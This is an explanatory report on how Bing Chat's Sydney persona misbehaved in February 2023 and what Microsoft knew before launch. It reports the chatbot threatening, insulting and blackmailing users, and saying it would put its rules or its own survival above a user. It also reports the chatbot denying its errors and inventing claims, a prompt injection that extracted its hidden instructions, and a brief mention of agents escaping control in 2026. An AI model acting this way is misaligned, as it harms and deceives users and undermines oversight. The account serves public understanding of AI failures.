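# Bing Chat's Sydney persona in February 2023: how the failure was found and whether it was corrected

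## Bing Chat, Sydney and the claim the case is used to test

Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, was a chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine, Bing, and opened to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. It ran on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next) made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them, often under the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges. People cite the episode as evidence both for and against the claim that releasing AI systems step by step reveals failures early and gets them fixed.

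### The launch

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and drew an enormous audience within weeks. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further multi-year investment in OpenAI, and on 6 February Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft presented "the new Bing" and a new version of its Edge browser as a "copilot for the web". Microsoft estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily search queries go unanswered, because people ask questions too complex for a list of links, and it intended Bing Chat to handle those questions. A user could ask it to plan a trip, ask for more detail, and follow links to the web pages behind the answer. It could also write emails, quizzes and poems.

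At first, few people could use the full preview. It ran only on desktop computers and had a waiting list, which Microsoft said a million people joined within 48 hours. Anyone could try some sample queries at Bing.com. Microsoft planned to let in millions over the following weeks, and one of its stated reasons for going public was to "get the critical feedback required to improve our models as we scale". It dropped the waiting list on 4 May.

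Microsoft and OpenAI had tested the system internally before the preview opened. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the system last updated that April, dates the company's first work with the OpenAI model to late summer 2022. Red teams (testers who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) from both companies tried the model without added safeguards to see what harm they could get out of it. More rounds followed on the Bing application itself, and other testers, who were not trying to attack the system, looked for ordinary shortcomings.

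Microsoft also built a partly automated test. One program simulated the user, following templates that experts had written to lead a conversation towards harmful content. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations under guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft did not say whether this test was running before 7 February. Microsoft's examples of the harms it measured were jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules), harmful content, and statements with no support in the search results. A declaration of love late in a long conversation does not clearly fit any of these categories.

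At the launch Microsoft did not name the model, describing it only as a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. It gave the name Prometheus to its own techniques for working with that model. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing was running on it. GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4* quoted Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, telling preview users that they had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". His statement, which also appeared in Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023), covered the whole five weeks since the launch.

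The hostile conversations of February therefore came from a system built on a model OpenAI had not yet announced, and outsiders trying to explain them had to guess which model it was. The phrase "an early version" also doesn't specify how far the training of the model inside Bing differed from that of the GPT-4 OpenAI released in March, so the good behaviour of one is weak evidence about the other.

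### How Bing Chat produced a reply

The model was only one part of the system. When a user typed a message, Bing usually ran one or more web searches, then assembled a single text for the model to continue. According to Microsoft, that text contained the user's new message, the recent conversation, the top search results, and a set of hidden instructions that the company called the metaprompt. Such instructions, more commonly called a system prompt, come before every conversation and tell the model what it is and how it should behave. Microsoft gave "communicate in the user's language of choice" as an example of a line in a metaprompt.

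The model wrote a plausible continuation of the assembled text. Its general habits came from training, and the rest of its behavior depended on that text, which was also its only memory of the conversation. At each turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply), Bing fed the earlier turns back in, including the chatbot's own replies, and it cleared them when the session ended. A strange reply at turn ten was therefore part of the text from which the model produced turn eleven. In a long session, the conversation could also come to outweigh the hidden instructions at the top, simply because it contained more text.

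The search results also brought text into the conversation that neither Microsoft nor the user had written. Their purpose was to ground the answers in pages a reader could check. But once people began to post and write articles about Bing Chat, a search could return those articles, and the chatbot could respond to its own press coverage.

The last layer was a set of classifiers, smaller programs that sort text into categories and flag what looks harmful. They checked both the user's messages and the model's replies. If they flagged something, the system could withhold a reply, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search. Users also saw replies build up on the screen and then vanish, replaced by a stock message, although Microsoft described the filter as acting before the user sees anything. This probably happened because Bing Chat displayed words as the model generated them,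 so a filter judging the longer text acted too late to hide the beginning. As a result, some of the worst replies survive only because a user took a screenshot before they were deleted.

Some of these layers are much easier to change than others. Microsoft could rewrite the system prompt, adjust a classifier or shorten a session in hours or days without changing the model. Changing the model's behavior through more training is slower and may disturb abilities that worked well before. It was further complicated here because Microsoft ran the product and received the complaints, but OpenAI had done the original training.

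### Where the name Sydney came from

Sydney began as an internal code name that Microsoft had used since late 2020 for Bing chatbots built on earlier models. Microsoft tested some of those chatbots in India. The name was still in the system prompt when the new Bing launched.

On 8 February 2023, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Bing Chat to print its hidden instructions. He used a prompt injection, a message written so that the model treats it as a new instruction that overrides the old ones. The hidden instructions repeatedly called the model Sydney, but required it to identify itself as "Bing Search" and not to disclose the alias "Sydney". A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed on 14 February that the instructions were genuine, and the company described Sydney as an old code name that it was phasing out.

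A simple explanation for the chatbot's use of the name is that the system prompt contained it. An instruction to keep a name secret has to include the name, so the model had it available in every conversation. This may not be the full explanation. If Microsoft or OpenAI had also trained the model on conversations from the earlier trials, the model could have learned to use the name, and removing it from the system prompt would not have undone that. The name also does not explain the chatbot's hostility, since a chatbot called Sydney could just as well have been polite.

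People soon used "Sydney" more loosely, for the hostile or infatuated character that Bing Chat often showed, whether or not it used the name in that conversation. Both uses are now standard. The same model produced both this character and the helpful search assistant, depending on the text it was given to continue.

### The claim: learning by releasing in steps

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing AI systems in steps "iterative deployment", and was arguing for it before Bing Chat opened. In an article that still described GPT-4 as a rumour, The Decoder quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising to "try to make our mistakes while the stakes are low".

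The best-known statement of the claim is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which the newsletter Last Week in AI dates to 24 February 2023, a week after Microsoft capped conversations. The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman argued that planning "in a vacuum" is very difficult because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, and that a developer that waits until its system is very powerful may get only one chance to make it safe. He thought it better to release weaker systems first and learn from them, through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of releasing systems came to outweigh the benefits.

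Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (published around March 2025), OpenAI tied the policy to a view of how AI develops. It said it had once pictured AGI as a sudden leap. If that were right, today's systems would be useful mainly for practising extreme caution, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, an early model that it at first held back. It had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems, in which each system is good practice for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It added that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had accused the company of rewriting its own history, and thought the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible proof of immediate danger.

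OpenAI has continued to defend iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, a post of 26 April, Altman (2026) called it "one of the most important things we've figured out", though not the company's only safety strategy, and promised, "We will not get everything right, but we will learn quickly and course-correct." He most recently restated this view on 18 November 2026 at the DealBook Summit, a business conference in New York, after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped control and broken into several companies' systems. According to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a New York Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Altman described those incidents as lessons in a learning process and argued that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe.

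Part of this argument is that people and governments need time to get used to AI, and gradual release gives them some. Bing Chat may well have helped them adjust, since it showed a very large audience what a language model can do when it goes wrong. The case can test the part of the argument about developers. OpenAI has never set that part out as a forecast, but the feedback loop works only if failures surface early, while they still do little harm, and somebody then corrects them so that the next system is better.

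One prediction can be true without the other. A company may hear of a fault on the first day and never find its underlying cause, or hear of it very late and then repair it thoroughly. Testing the first prediction also requires a definition of "early", which can mean before the product reaches millions of people or soon after the first user ran into the problem. A failure may be early by one measure and late by the other. If testers had already found a fault in private, or easily could have, its discovery should not be credited to public release.

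It is fair to hold Microsoft's product to a standard that OpenAI wrote, because Microsoft described its own "incremental release strategy" in much the same terms. It said a small preview would show how people used and misused Bing Chat, so that the company could deal with problems "before broader release". The case does not fit the theory neatly, though, because the policy is to practise on weaker systems, and Bing Chat gave the public its first access to the strongest model OpenAI had on offer, five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

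### Detection, containment and corrective action

Arguments about Bing Chat often go wrong because the words "found" and "fixed" are imprecise. Quality management, the discipline that factories and hospitals use to deal with defects, has more exact terms. In ISO 9000, the international standard for the field's vocabulary, a correction removes a fault that someone has found, while a corrective action removes the fault's cause so that it does not happen again. A fault may have more than one cause, according to the standard. Manufacturers also use the term containment for a measure that keeps a fault from occurring or from reaching customers while its cause remains.

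Suppose a tenant notices water dripping from the ceiling in November and the landlord hears about it in January. Mopping the floor is a correction. Putting a bucket under the drip is containment, because the floor stays dry only while somebody keeps emptying the bucket, and the roof is still cracked. Replacing the cracked tile is corrective action. Detection here means the point at which someone able to act on a failure learns of it. The leak was therefore detected in January, because the tenant could not send for a roofer.

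In a large company, it can be hard to say when a failure was detected. A complaint on a support forum that no engineer reads does not yet count as detection, and a tester who sees the problem but has no say over the product is a borderline case. For Bing Chat, the date of detection depends on who at Microsoft or OpenAI knew what, and when.

The remedies are even harder to classify, because doing so with confidence requires some view of the cause. Deleting one threatening reply is plainly a correction. Capping the length of conversations seems only to contain the problem, at least if the tendency to turn hostile lay in the model. But if the system prompt caused the trouble, rewriting a few lines of it could have been true corrective action. A period without hostile replies is not much help by itself, because either containment or a real fix would produce one. A better test is to remove a restriction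 such as the cap and see whether long conversations turn hostile again.

The evidence consists of conversations that users published, traces of trials before the launch, statements by Microsoft and insiders, observations of the chatbot after the restrictions, and later experiments on other models. Microsoft never published most of the logs, so outsiders cannot work out how common the hostile conversations were. They can read only those that somebody thought worth sharing.

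## Published conversations from the first ten days

Almost everything the public learned about Bing Chat's hostility in February 2023 came from users who posted their conversations, mostly on Reddit and Twitter, and from journalists who then tried the chatbot themselves. The best-known cases fall between 8 February, the day after the launch, and 16 February, the day before Microsoft capped sessions at five turns. The New York Times printed one conversation in full, but others survive only as a few screenshots or a reporter's description, which makes them weaker evidence.

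### From the leaked instructions to the cap

Two users published Bing Chat's hidden instructions before anyone drew attention to a hostile reply. Kevin Liu obtained them on 8 February, and Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, posted much the same text on Twitter the next day. Neither exchange was hostile. The leak mattered mainly because it put the name Sydney, the rules and both students' names on the open web, where Bing Chat could find them by searching. The technology site Ars Technica covered the leak on 10 February, according to a timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024).

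On Sunday 12 February, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing Chat where *Avatar* was showing. Bing Chat assumed the user meant the 2009 film. When the user named the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*, it replied that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022, but it also correctly gave the day's date as 12 February 2023. The user pointed out the contradiction, and the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and the film was still ten months off. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. Finally, it told the user to apologise, drop the subject or start again "with a better attitude", and buttons under the message offered the first two options. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the argument at length in *Bing*, a blog post of 15 February.

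Microsoft was now admitting people from the waiting list, and reports multiplied. On Monday 13 February another Reddit user, mirobin, described asking Bing Chat whether it was vulnerable to prompt injection. When the chatbot said it was not, mirobin told it to read an Ars Technica article about Liu, and it became very hostile and ended the chat. Benj Edwards (2023) reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* that two other people had run similar prompts for the site to check the story. The wording changed from session to session, but the chatbot kept rejecting the article and accused Liu of faking his screenshots.

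That same Monday, a user called yaosio asked Bing Chat, apparently without meaning to provoke it, whether it remembered their previous session. It replied that it did and produced an empty box. Two messages later, it wrote that it felt sad and scared.

The story reached the business press on Tuesday 14 February with Pringle (2023), *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*. Von Hagen, after joking with friends about what AIs must think of them, asked Bing Chat what it knew about him. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reported that Bing Chat correctly listed his public details, then warned that he was a potential threat. On the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had a two-hour conversation with Bing Chat. Two days later he published the transcript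 and his account of the conversation, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023).

Most of the conversations published on Wednesday came from reporters. Nathan Edwards, a reviews editor at the technology site The Verge, got Bing Chat to claim that it had watched its own developers through their laptop cameras, fallen in love with one of them and committed a murder. The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) included the claim about the cameras. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) noted that the chatbot almost certainly could not do this.

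Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press asked Bing Chat about the agency's coverage of the chatbot's mistakes. O'Brien recounted in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that it denied the mistakes, accused him of lying, claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

On Thursday 16 February, Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording of the last of the well-known threats, in which the chatbot threatened him and then deleted its messages. In his caption, which My Modern Met reproduced, he wrote that it had threatened him for exposing its plans to Roose. On Friday, as Microsoft was bringing in the cap, Harrison Dupré reported in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that Bing Chat was now denouncing Benj Edwards for his article about its anger at the earlier article.

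In the table, a turn number counts the user's messages up to the one that drew the first hostile reply.

| Date | Who found it | What the user had asked | Turn at which it became hostile | From the chatbot's text | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Feb | Kevin Liu | For its hidden instructions | Not hostile | "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging" | Benj Edwards |
| 9 Feb | Marvin von Hagen | For its hidden instructions | Not hostile | "confidential and permanent" | TIME |
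| 12 Feb | Curious_Evolver | Where the new *Avatar* film was showing | About 8 | "You are wasting my time and yours." | Willison |
| 13 Feb | mirobin; two testers for Ars Technica | To read an article about Liu's discovery | About 2, by mirobin's description | "It is a hoax" | Benj Edwards |
| 14 Feb | Marvin von Hagen | What it knew and thought of him | 1 | "My rules are more important than not harming you" | Willison |
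| 14 Feb | Kevin Roose | About its feelings, rules and "shadow self" | 27 (declared love at 44) | "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you." | Roose |
| 15 Feb | Nathan Edwards | For gossip about Microsoft | Unknown; he was not its target | "I had access to their webcams" | The Verge |
| 15 Feb | Matt O'Brien | About press reports of its errors | "a handful" | "one of the most evil and worst people in history" | O’Brien |
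| 16 Feb | Seth Lazar | Unclear; he had brought up Roose | Unknown | "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you" | TIME |

### How long it took

Microsoft wrote on the night of 15 February that Bing Chat was liable to go wrong in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". Roose's conversation was that long, but the others with a known count were shorter. Bing Chat threatened von Hagen after a single message, and it was telling the *Avatar* user to stop arguing at around the eighth, though Willison printed only highlights of that conversation, so the true number may be a little higher. O'Brien himself made the comparison with Microsoft's figure, reporting that the chatbot became defensive after "just a handful of questions".

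These counts are rough because "hostile" covers a wide range of behavior. The chatbot became defensive after a handful of questions from O'Brien, and the comparison with Hitler came later, after he had kept asking it to explain itself. The *Avatar* argument also got worse as it went on. Length probably made the hostility worse, but the hostility could begin without a long conversation. Short exchanges also fit in a screenshot, so they are more likely to circulate than a forty-turn conversation that went wrong at the end.

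In all the very short cases, Bing Chat had read text from the web. Before answering von Hagen, it searched for his name and for "Bing Chat" and found his tweets about its instructions. The user mirobin had told it to read a news article. A single message could therefore bring in a large amount of text about people attacking or exposing the chatbot, so the number of turns understates how much the model had read.

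### Roose's conversation, step by step

The New York Times printed all 61 of Roose's messages with the chatbot's replies, removing only some links, so his is the one famous case where a reader can follow the whole exchange from a greeting to the chatbot's declaration of love.

The first fourteen messages were mild. Bing Chat introduced itself as Bing and declined to give its code name, but when Roose guessed it, Bing Chat confirmed the guess by asking, "How did you know that?" It said it felt good about its rules and did not want to change any of them. Roose asked what new ability it would like, and it chose seeing images, starting with the Northern Lights. He then asked whether it had anxiety and what stressed it out, and it wrote that harmful requests made it sad and angry.

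In his fifteenth message, Roose introduced the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that a person hides and represses. The chatbot looked the term up, explained it, and said that it was "just a chat mode" and did not know whether it had a shadow self. Roose asked it to tap into that feeling and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It agreed, on the condition that this was an experiment and "not the real me", and wrote that such a self, if it existed, would be tired of its rules and the Bing team and would want to be free, powerful and alive. The headline over the transcript, "I Want to Be Alive", did not indicate that the chatbot was answering hypothetically.

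Roose then asked what destructive acts the shadow self might enjoy. Bing Chat began a list, but a stock message replaced it on the screen. It twice refused to show him the list again. When he rephrased the question as a pure hypothetical that broke no rules, it listed hacking, propaganda and fake accounts. He asked for something darker, and its reply mentioned a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes before the filter deleted that too. The chatbot asked to change the topic. Roose asked it, "as a friend", to keep going, and this twenty-seventh message drew the first hostile reply, which called him "pushy or manipulative". One message later, it told him to leave it alone.

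The quarrel ended when Roose apologised, the chatbot forgave him, and they agreed to be friends. For the next seven messages he asked about the people at Microsoft and OpenAI, especially those who had built it. It invented three of them, Alice, Bob and Carol, with surnames and funny anecdotes. When he doubted the names, it said they were aliases. He told it that this was unfair to it and that its makers were probably afraid of it, and it agreed both times. Four more messages were about what it could do without its rules, and the filter deleted an explanation of how it would hack into other systems. The chatbot ended the last of those four replies by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it, questions it soon kept repeating.

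At message 42, Roose answered, "i trust you and i like you!" The chatbot called him one of its favorite users and asked whether it could tell him a secret. He said yes and suggested "something you've never told anyone". At message 44, the chatbot wrote that it was Sydney and was in love with him.

Roose wrote in his introduction to the transcript that Sydney's confession of love came "out of nowhere". He had not mentioned romance, but he had spent half an hour or more on friendship, trust and vulnerability, and had just asked for a secret that nobody else had ever heard. Such a confession was a fairly predictable continuation, especially from a program that works by continuing text. Sydney's persistence afterwards is harder to attribute to Roose.

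He tried to change the subject five times:

- At message 50 he asked how it felt about its new responsibilities in a search engine. It replied that it hated them and cared only about him.
- At 52 he said he was uncomfortable and asked for another topic. It apologised, agreed, and proposed talking about "us".
- At 56 he suggested films. It liked romantic ones, and wanted to watch them with him.
- At 58 he asked which programming languages it knew. It listed Python, C++ and Java, then regretted not knowing "the language of love".
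- At 59 he asked it to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake.

Kevin Roose of The New York Times told Sydney that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. Sydney replied that the dinner had been boring.

Roose's question about rakes stopped the declarations of love for a while. Bing Chat ran a search and returned sensible advice on handles and tines, and its next reply was only a little warm. It asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. Roose wrote "no, but i get the feeling you do", and the declarations resumed. He wrote in his column that the chatbot "still wouldn't drop" its quest, but his reply came close to inviting the final relapse. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, held long conversations with the chatbot that same week and had also noticed that it was much more likely to go back to being ordinary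 Bing after a reply built on search results.

### Provoked and unprovoked cases

Many of the people posting screenshots wanted to see the chatbot misbehave, as The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* noted at the time. It quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying, "It's human nature to try to break these things." How much this excuses the chatbot's behavior varies from one conversation to another.

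The *Avatar* argument is the clearest unprovoked case. The user wanted film times and corrected Bing Chat's mistake repeatedly, with fair patience. The magazine Dazed described a similar dispute in which Bing Chat told a technology journalist that he was making himself "look foolish and stubborn" over the history of his own high school. The question yaosio asked about memory was also innocent, although the reply was distressed rather than hostile.

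At the other end are conversations in which the user more or less asked for the behavior. Thompson got an aggressive alter ego called Venom by asking the chatbot to imagine an AI that was its opposite. The claim about webcams came after the reporter asked for inside gossip about Microsoft, according to *Bing Unbound*, a 2023 roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Verge conceded that its staff member had been steering the conversation. Roose's list of destructive acts also belongs here, since he acknowledged in his column that he had deliberately pushed the system out of its comfort zone.

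Von Hagen's case falls somewhere in between. Asking a search engine about yourself is normal, but in the version Willison quoted, he also asked the chatbot whether it was more important to protect its rules from him or not to harm him. The most menacing sentence in the reply answers that question. Much of the rest loosely paraphrases the leaked instructions. The line that became famous, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", continues with an exception for requests for harmful content and a promise to perform "a similar but harmless task", which is nearly the wording of the safety rules von Hagen had posted. The chatbot also threatened to report him to the authorities, which those rules don't provide for.

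The fullest argument over whether users had coaxed the chatbot into its behavior took place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, posted about a dozen examples there in mid-February and suggested that something had gone badly wrong in the model's training. Several commenters thought the users were partly to blame. One compared the prompts to how a person talks when trying to upset someone without being openly aggressive, and said that the chatbot had turned defensive only once in about a week of ordinary, friendly use. Another argued that a program built to predict the desired answer will detect when a user wants a strange one and supply it.

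The opposing view was that users had been provoking the chatbot rather than programming it. One commenter wrote that people generally had to ask ChatGPT to play an evil character before it became malicious, often with some trick to get around its training. Bing Chat needed no such request. It responded with the same recognisable style of grievance whether a user called it "kiddo" or had it look up somebody who had written about prompt injection. Another commenter, who had used it about four times, had provoked it with a harmless question about ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. Someone who normally found such failures "cheesy", because a human had worked so hard to produce them, found this one more worrying because it seemed accidental.

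In *AI #1* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Hubinger's examples one by one. He found the behavior worrying and the product plainly unready. But he also thought The Verge's example was "clearly primed" and noted that one of the insulted users had been hostile himself while claiming to have superpowers. He described Roose's method as that of a reporter working a source, who presses until the subject gets angry, then apologizes and flatters before pressing again.

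Coaxing explains the content of the strangest replies well, since a chatbot asked for its darkest fantasy will write something dark. It explains the insults much less well, because they appeared in arguments about a film and a school. The comparison with ChatGPT is also evidence against coaxing as the explanation. People had been trying to provoke ChatGPT since November, and O'Brien judged it far less likely to produce insults. That comparison rests on general experience, though, and none of these writers published results from sending the same messages to both systems.

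The failures also differed in how easily testers could have found them before release. Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is at least arguable for a confession of love at turn 44, but hard to believe of the *Avatar* dispute, which required only a tester who asked about a recent film and didn't give in. The replies to mirobin, von Hagen and O'Brien depended on tweets and articles about the chatbot, which could hardly have existed in such numbers before the public had access to it. A tester could have written a fake article and fed it in, but would have had to think of doing so.

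### What the conversations can and cannot establish

Screenshots are easy to fake, and several careful people at first thought these had been. Willison wrote that the *Avatar* exchange looked like a prank, but he decided it was probably real because it resembled other examples then surfacing and the user's comment history looked genuine. The Verge warned that it could not confirm every conversation, and the Washington Post said the same of the screenshots it described.

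There is strong evidence that the conversations are authentic. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, reproduced the argument about the year with a different film, *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, and the chatbot called him "confused or delusional". Testers for Ars Technica repeated mirobin's result, although one of them, von Hagen, was already involved in the story. Reporters at several news organisations saw the behavior themselves, and Lazar had a screen recording. Hubinger also argued that a human forger would find the replies' odd style tedious to keep up, because sentence after sentence begins with the same words. This repetition appears throughout Roose's transcript, the *Avatar* screenshots and the outburst at O'Brien ("You're lying to me. You're lying to yourself.").

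The exact wording is less certain, because the chatbot's threat against von Hagen circulated in at least three versions. Willison quoted it calling him a threat to its "integrity and safety", TIME quoted "integrity and confidentiality", and the Washington Post quoted "security and privacy". Tangermann, in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, quoted a different line, in which the chatbot would probably choose its own survival over his. Most likely, von Hagen asked more than once and got a different answer each time, because the model's wording is partly random. That makes the threat more credible, since it recurred, but nobody can check a given screenshot by typing the same question. Microsoft was also changing the system during those days, so a failed attempt to reproduce a reply was only weak evidence that the reply was fake.

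The chatbot's own answers could not show whether a published conversation was real. When the Associated Press asked it for comment on Thursday, it wrote that it did not recall speaking to the agency or comparing anyone to Hitler. It had no memory of earlier sessions, so it would have written much the same whether or not the conversation had happened. When given a link to Willison's post, it called the post fiction.

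A screenshot also leaves out the hidden instructions and search results that helped produce the reply. Excerpts leave out even more. O'Brien described his exchange and quoted the worst lines, so a reader cannot tell how hard he pressed or what the chatbot wrote in between. Mowshowitz preferred the New York Times's treatment because it included the complete transcript. Without that transcript, no one could dispute Roose's phrase "out of nowhere".

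Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president, played down how often Bing gave hostile replies. He told NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) that there were "literally a handful" of cases among the million people then testing it. But his count included only the cases he knew of, which depended on testers complaining or posting about them. He gave no sign that Microsoft had searched its logs for hostile replies and counted them. The company also told the Washington Post that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. If testers held a million conversations, 100,000 would have been longer than that, and several of the known failures happened in short ones. The published record doesn't establish whether hostile replies were very rare or fairly common.

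People are also more likely to post failures that are funny or frightening, while dull ones can go unnoticed even in public. At the launch on 7 February, Microsoft demonstrated Bing Chat summarising the clothing company Gap's financial results, and many of the figures were made up. The mistakes went unnoticed until a reader named Dmitri Brereton checked them against the original documents. A user who believed a wrong number had nothing to post, and most people who got one curt reply and went back to Google probably didn't either.

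The published cases show that Microsoft knew about the strange replies by 15 February at the latest, eight days after the launch and three days after the argument about *Avatar*. Its communications director answered The Verge's questions about them, and in a blog post that night the company acknowledged a style "we didn't intend". Conversations from the public preview cannot show whether anyone at Microsoft knew before it opened.

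## Trial records and insider accounts from before the launch

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, defended the public preview by telling Roose that conversations like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and added that he was glad the discussion was happening in the open. Yusuf Mehdi made a similar argument that month. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quoted him as telling Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Few people would dispute Mehdi's version, but Scott made a factual claim that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier trials. The company had been testing a chatbot called Sydney on people in India well before February 2023, and at least one of them had complained in writing.

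### The complaint of 23 November 2022

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted some of the chatbot's replies on Microsoft's public support forum under the title "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), an article in Fortune, recounts that the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta then threatened to report it, it replied that this was useless, that Gupta was "either foolish or hopeless" and that nobody would listen. It added, "You are irrelevant and doomed. You are wasting your time and energy." When Gupta talked of sharing screenshots, it called the idea futile and Gupta "either delusional or paranoid".

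Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, highlighted another passage, in which the chatbot called itself perfect and wrote, "I do not learn or change from your feedback." He also noticed that it had become obsessed with an imaginary battle between its creator and "Sophia".

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that, as the exchange went on, Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it. Its later replies therefore count as provoked. But comparing a chatbot to a robot is a mild provocation, and Gupta had not asked it to play a dark character or describe its secret wishes.

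Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* reported that other users further down the thread described similar trouble and pasted in the smiling emoji with which the chatbot ended most of its messages. Semafor quoted one who thought the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in his newsletter post *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023) that one of the later posts was from 5 December.

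A Microsoft support agent replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Microsoft had not yet announced a Bing chatbot, so an agent outside the project may never have heard of one. The thread attracted no wider notice until 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping company Nomic, linked to it on the social network Mastodon.

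Marcus at first thought the thread was a hoax, but changed his mind when he found it on Microsoft's own website. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them when Mollman asked. Their dates are the best evidence that they are authentic. Digital Trends found from the edit history that nobody had revised the question or the replies since first posting them. A forger would therefore have had to invent in November the manner that users encountered in February. The replies closely resemble those from February. The chatbot in the *Avatar* argument also complained of wasted time, and it called Marcus Hutchins "confused or delusional", again offering two insults as alternatives. The forum has since disappeared, but Willison notes that an archived copy of the thread survives.

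### "Literally zero negative feedback"

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, commented on the hostile conversations on Twitter later in February, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter copied out the exchange. Parakhin called them "a genuine surprise", because Sydney had been running in several markets for a year and had drawn "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He said the markets were mostly India and Indonesia. Semafor reported that he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

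A count of zero over a year and several countries could mean that the chatbot had behaved well, or that the team's methods were missing complaints of this kind. Gupta's thread shows that the second explanation was at least partly right. It is less clear what Parakhin conceded. He could have meant that his team never looked at the support forum, so the complaints never reached them. He could also have meant that the complaints were in data the team did look at, so somebody had the information and misclassified it, which is a different and arguably worse fault.

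His tweet also contains a likely reason, which is that the team had been "focusing on accuracy, RAI issues, security". RAI stands for responsible AI, Microsoft's label for its work on ethics and safety. Telling a user she is doomed is not an accuracy problem like a wrong film time, or a security problem like a data leak. It might count as a responsible-AI issue, but ordinary insults and declarations of love do not clearly fit any of the harms that Microsoft has said it measured.

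Before the launch, Microsoft found and acted on the kinds of fault it was looking for. Jordi Ribas, the executive who ran Bing, told the Associated Press in the week of the launch that even in November the technology "still was not at the level that we needed", because it made up wrong answers. Microsoft also wanted more time to connect it to live search results. The agency's report, reproduced in Picciano's *Microsoft looks to tame the nasty side of its Bing*, concluded that it was unclear how much Microsoft had known about the chatbot's aggression. So in the month Gupta complained, Microsoft judged its chatbot unfit for release, apparently only because it was inaccurate.

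Semafor's reporter was willing to forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts, but she was less forgiving about the general danger, since rogue chatbots had embarrassed companies for years. Microsoft had withdrawn its own Twitter bot, Tay, within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist and sexist messages. Scott told the podcast Hard Fork in February 2023 that Tay had taught the company it had to solve such problems before trying again. Tay is an imperfect precedent because users deliberately corrupted it, but it still gave Microsoft reason to check how its next chatbot responded to users who provoked it.

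### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, which built the model, had also warned Microsoft early that year to move more slowly. OpenAI cautioned that it would take time to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers, according to the Journal. Engadget's summary of the story, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, says OpenAI thought it risky to put GPT-4 into Bing without training it further, and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

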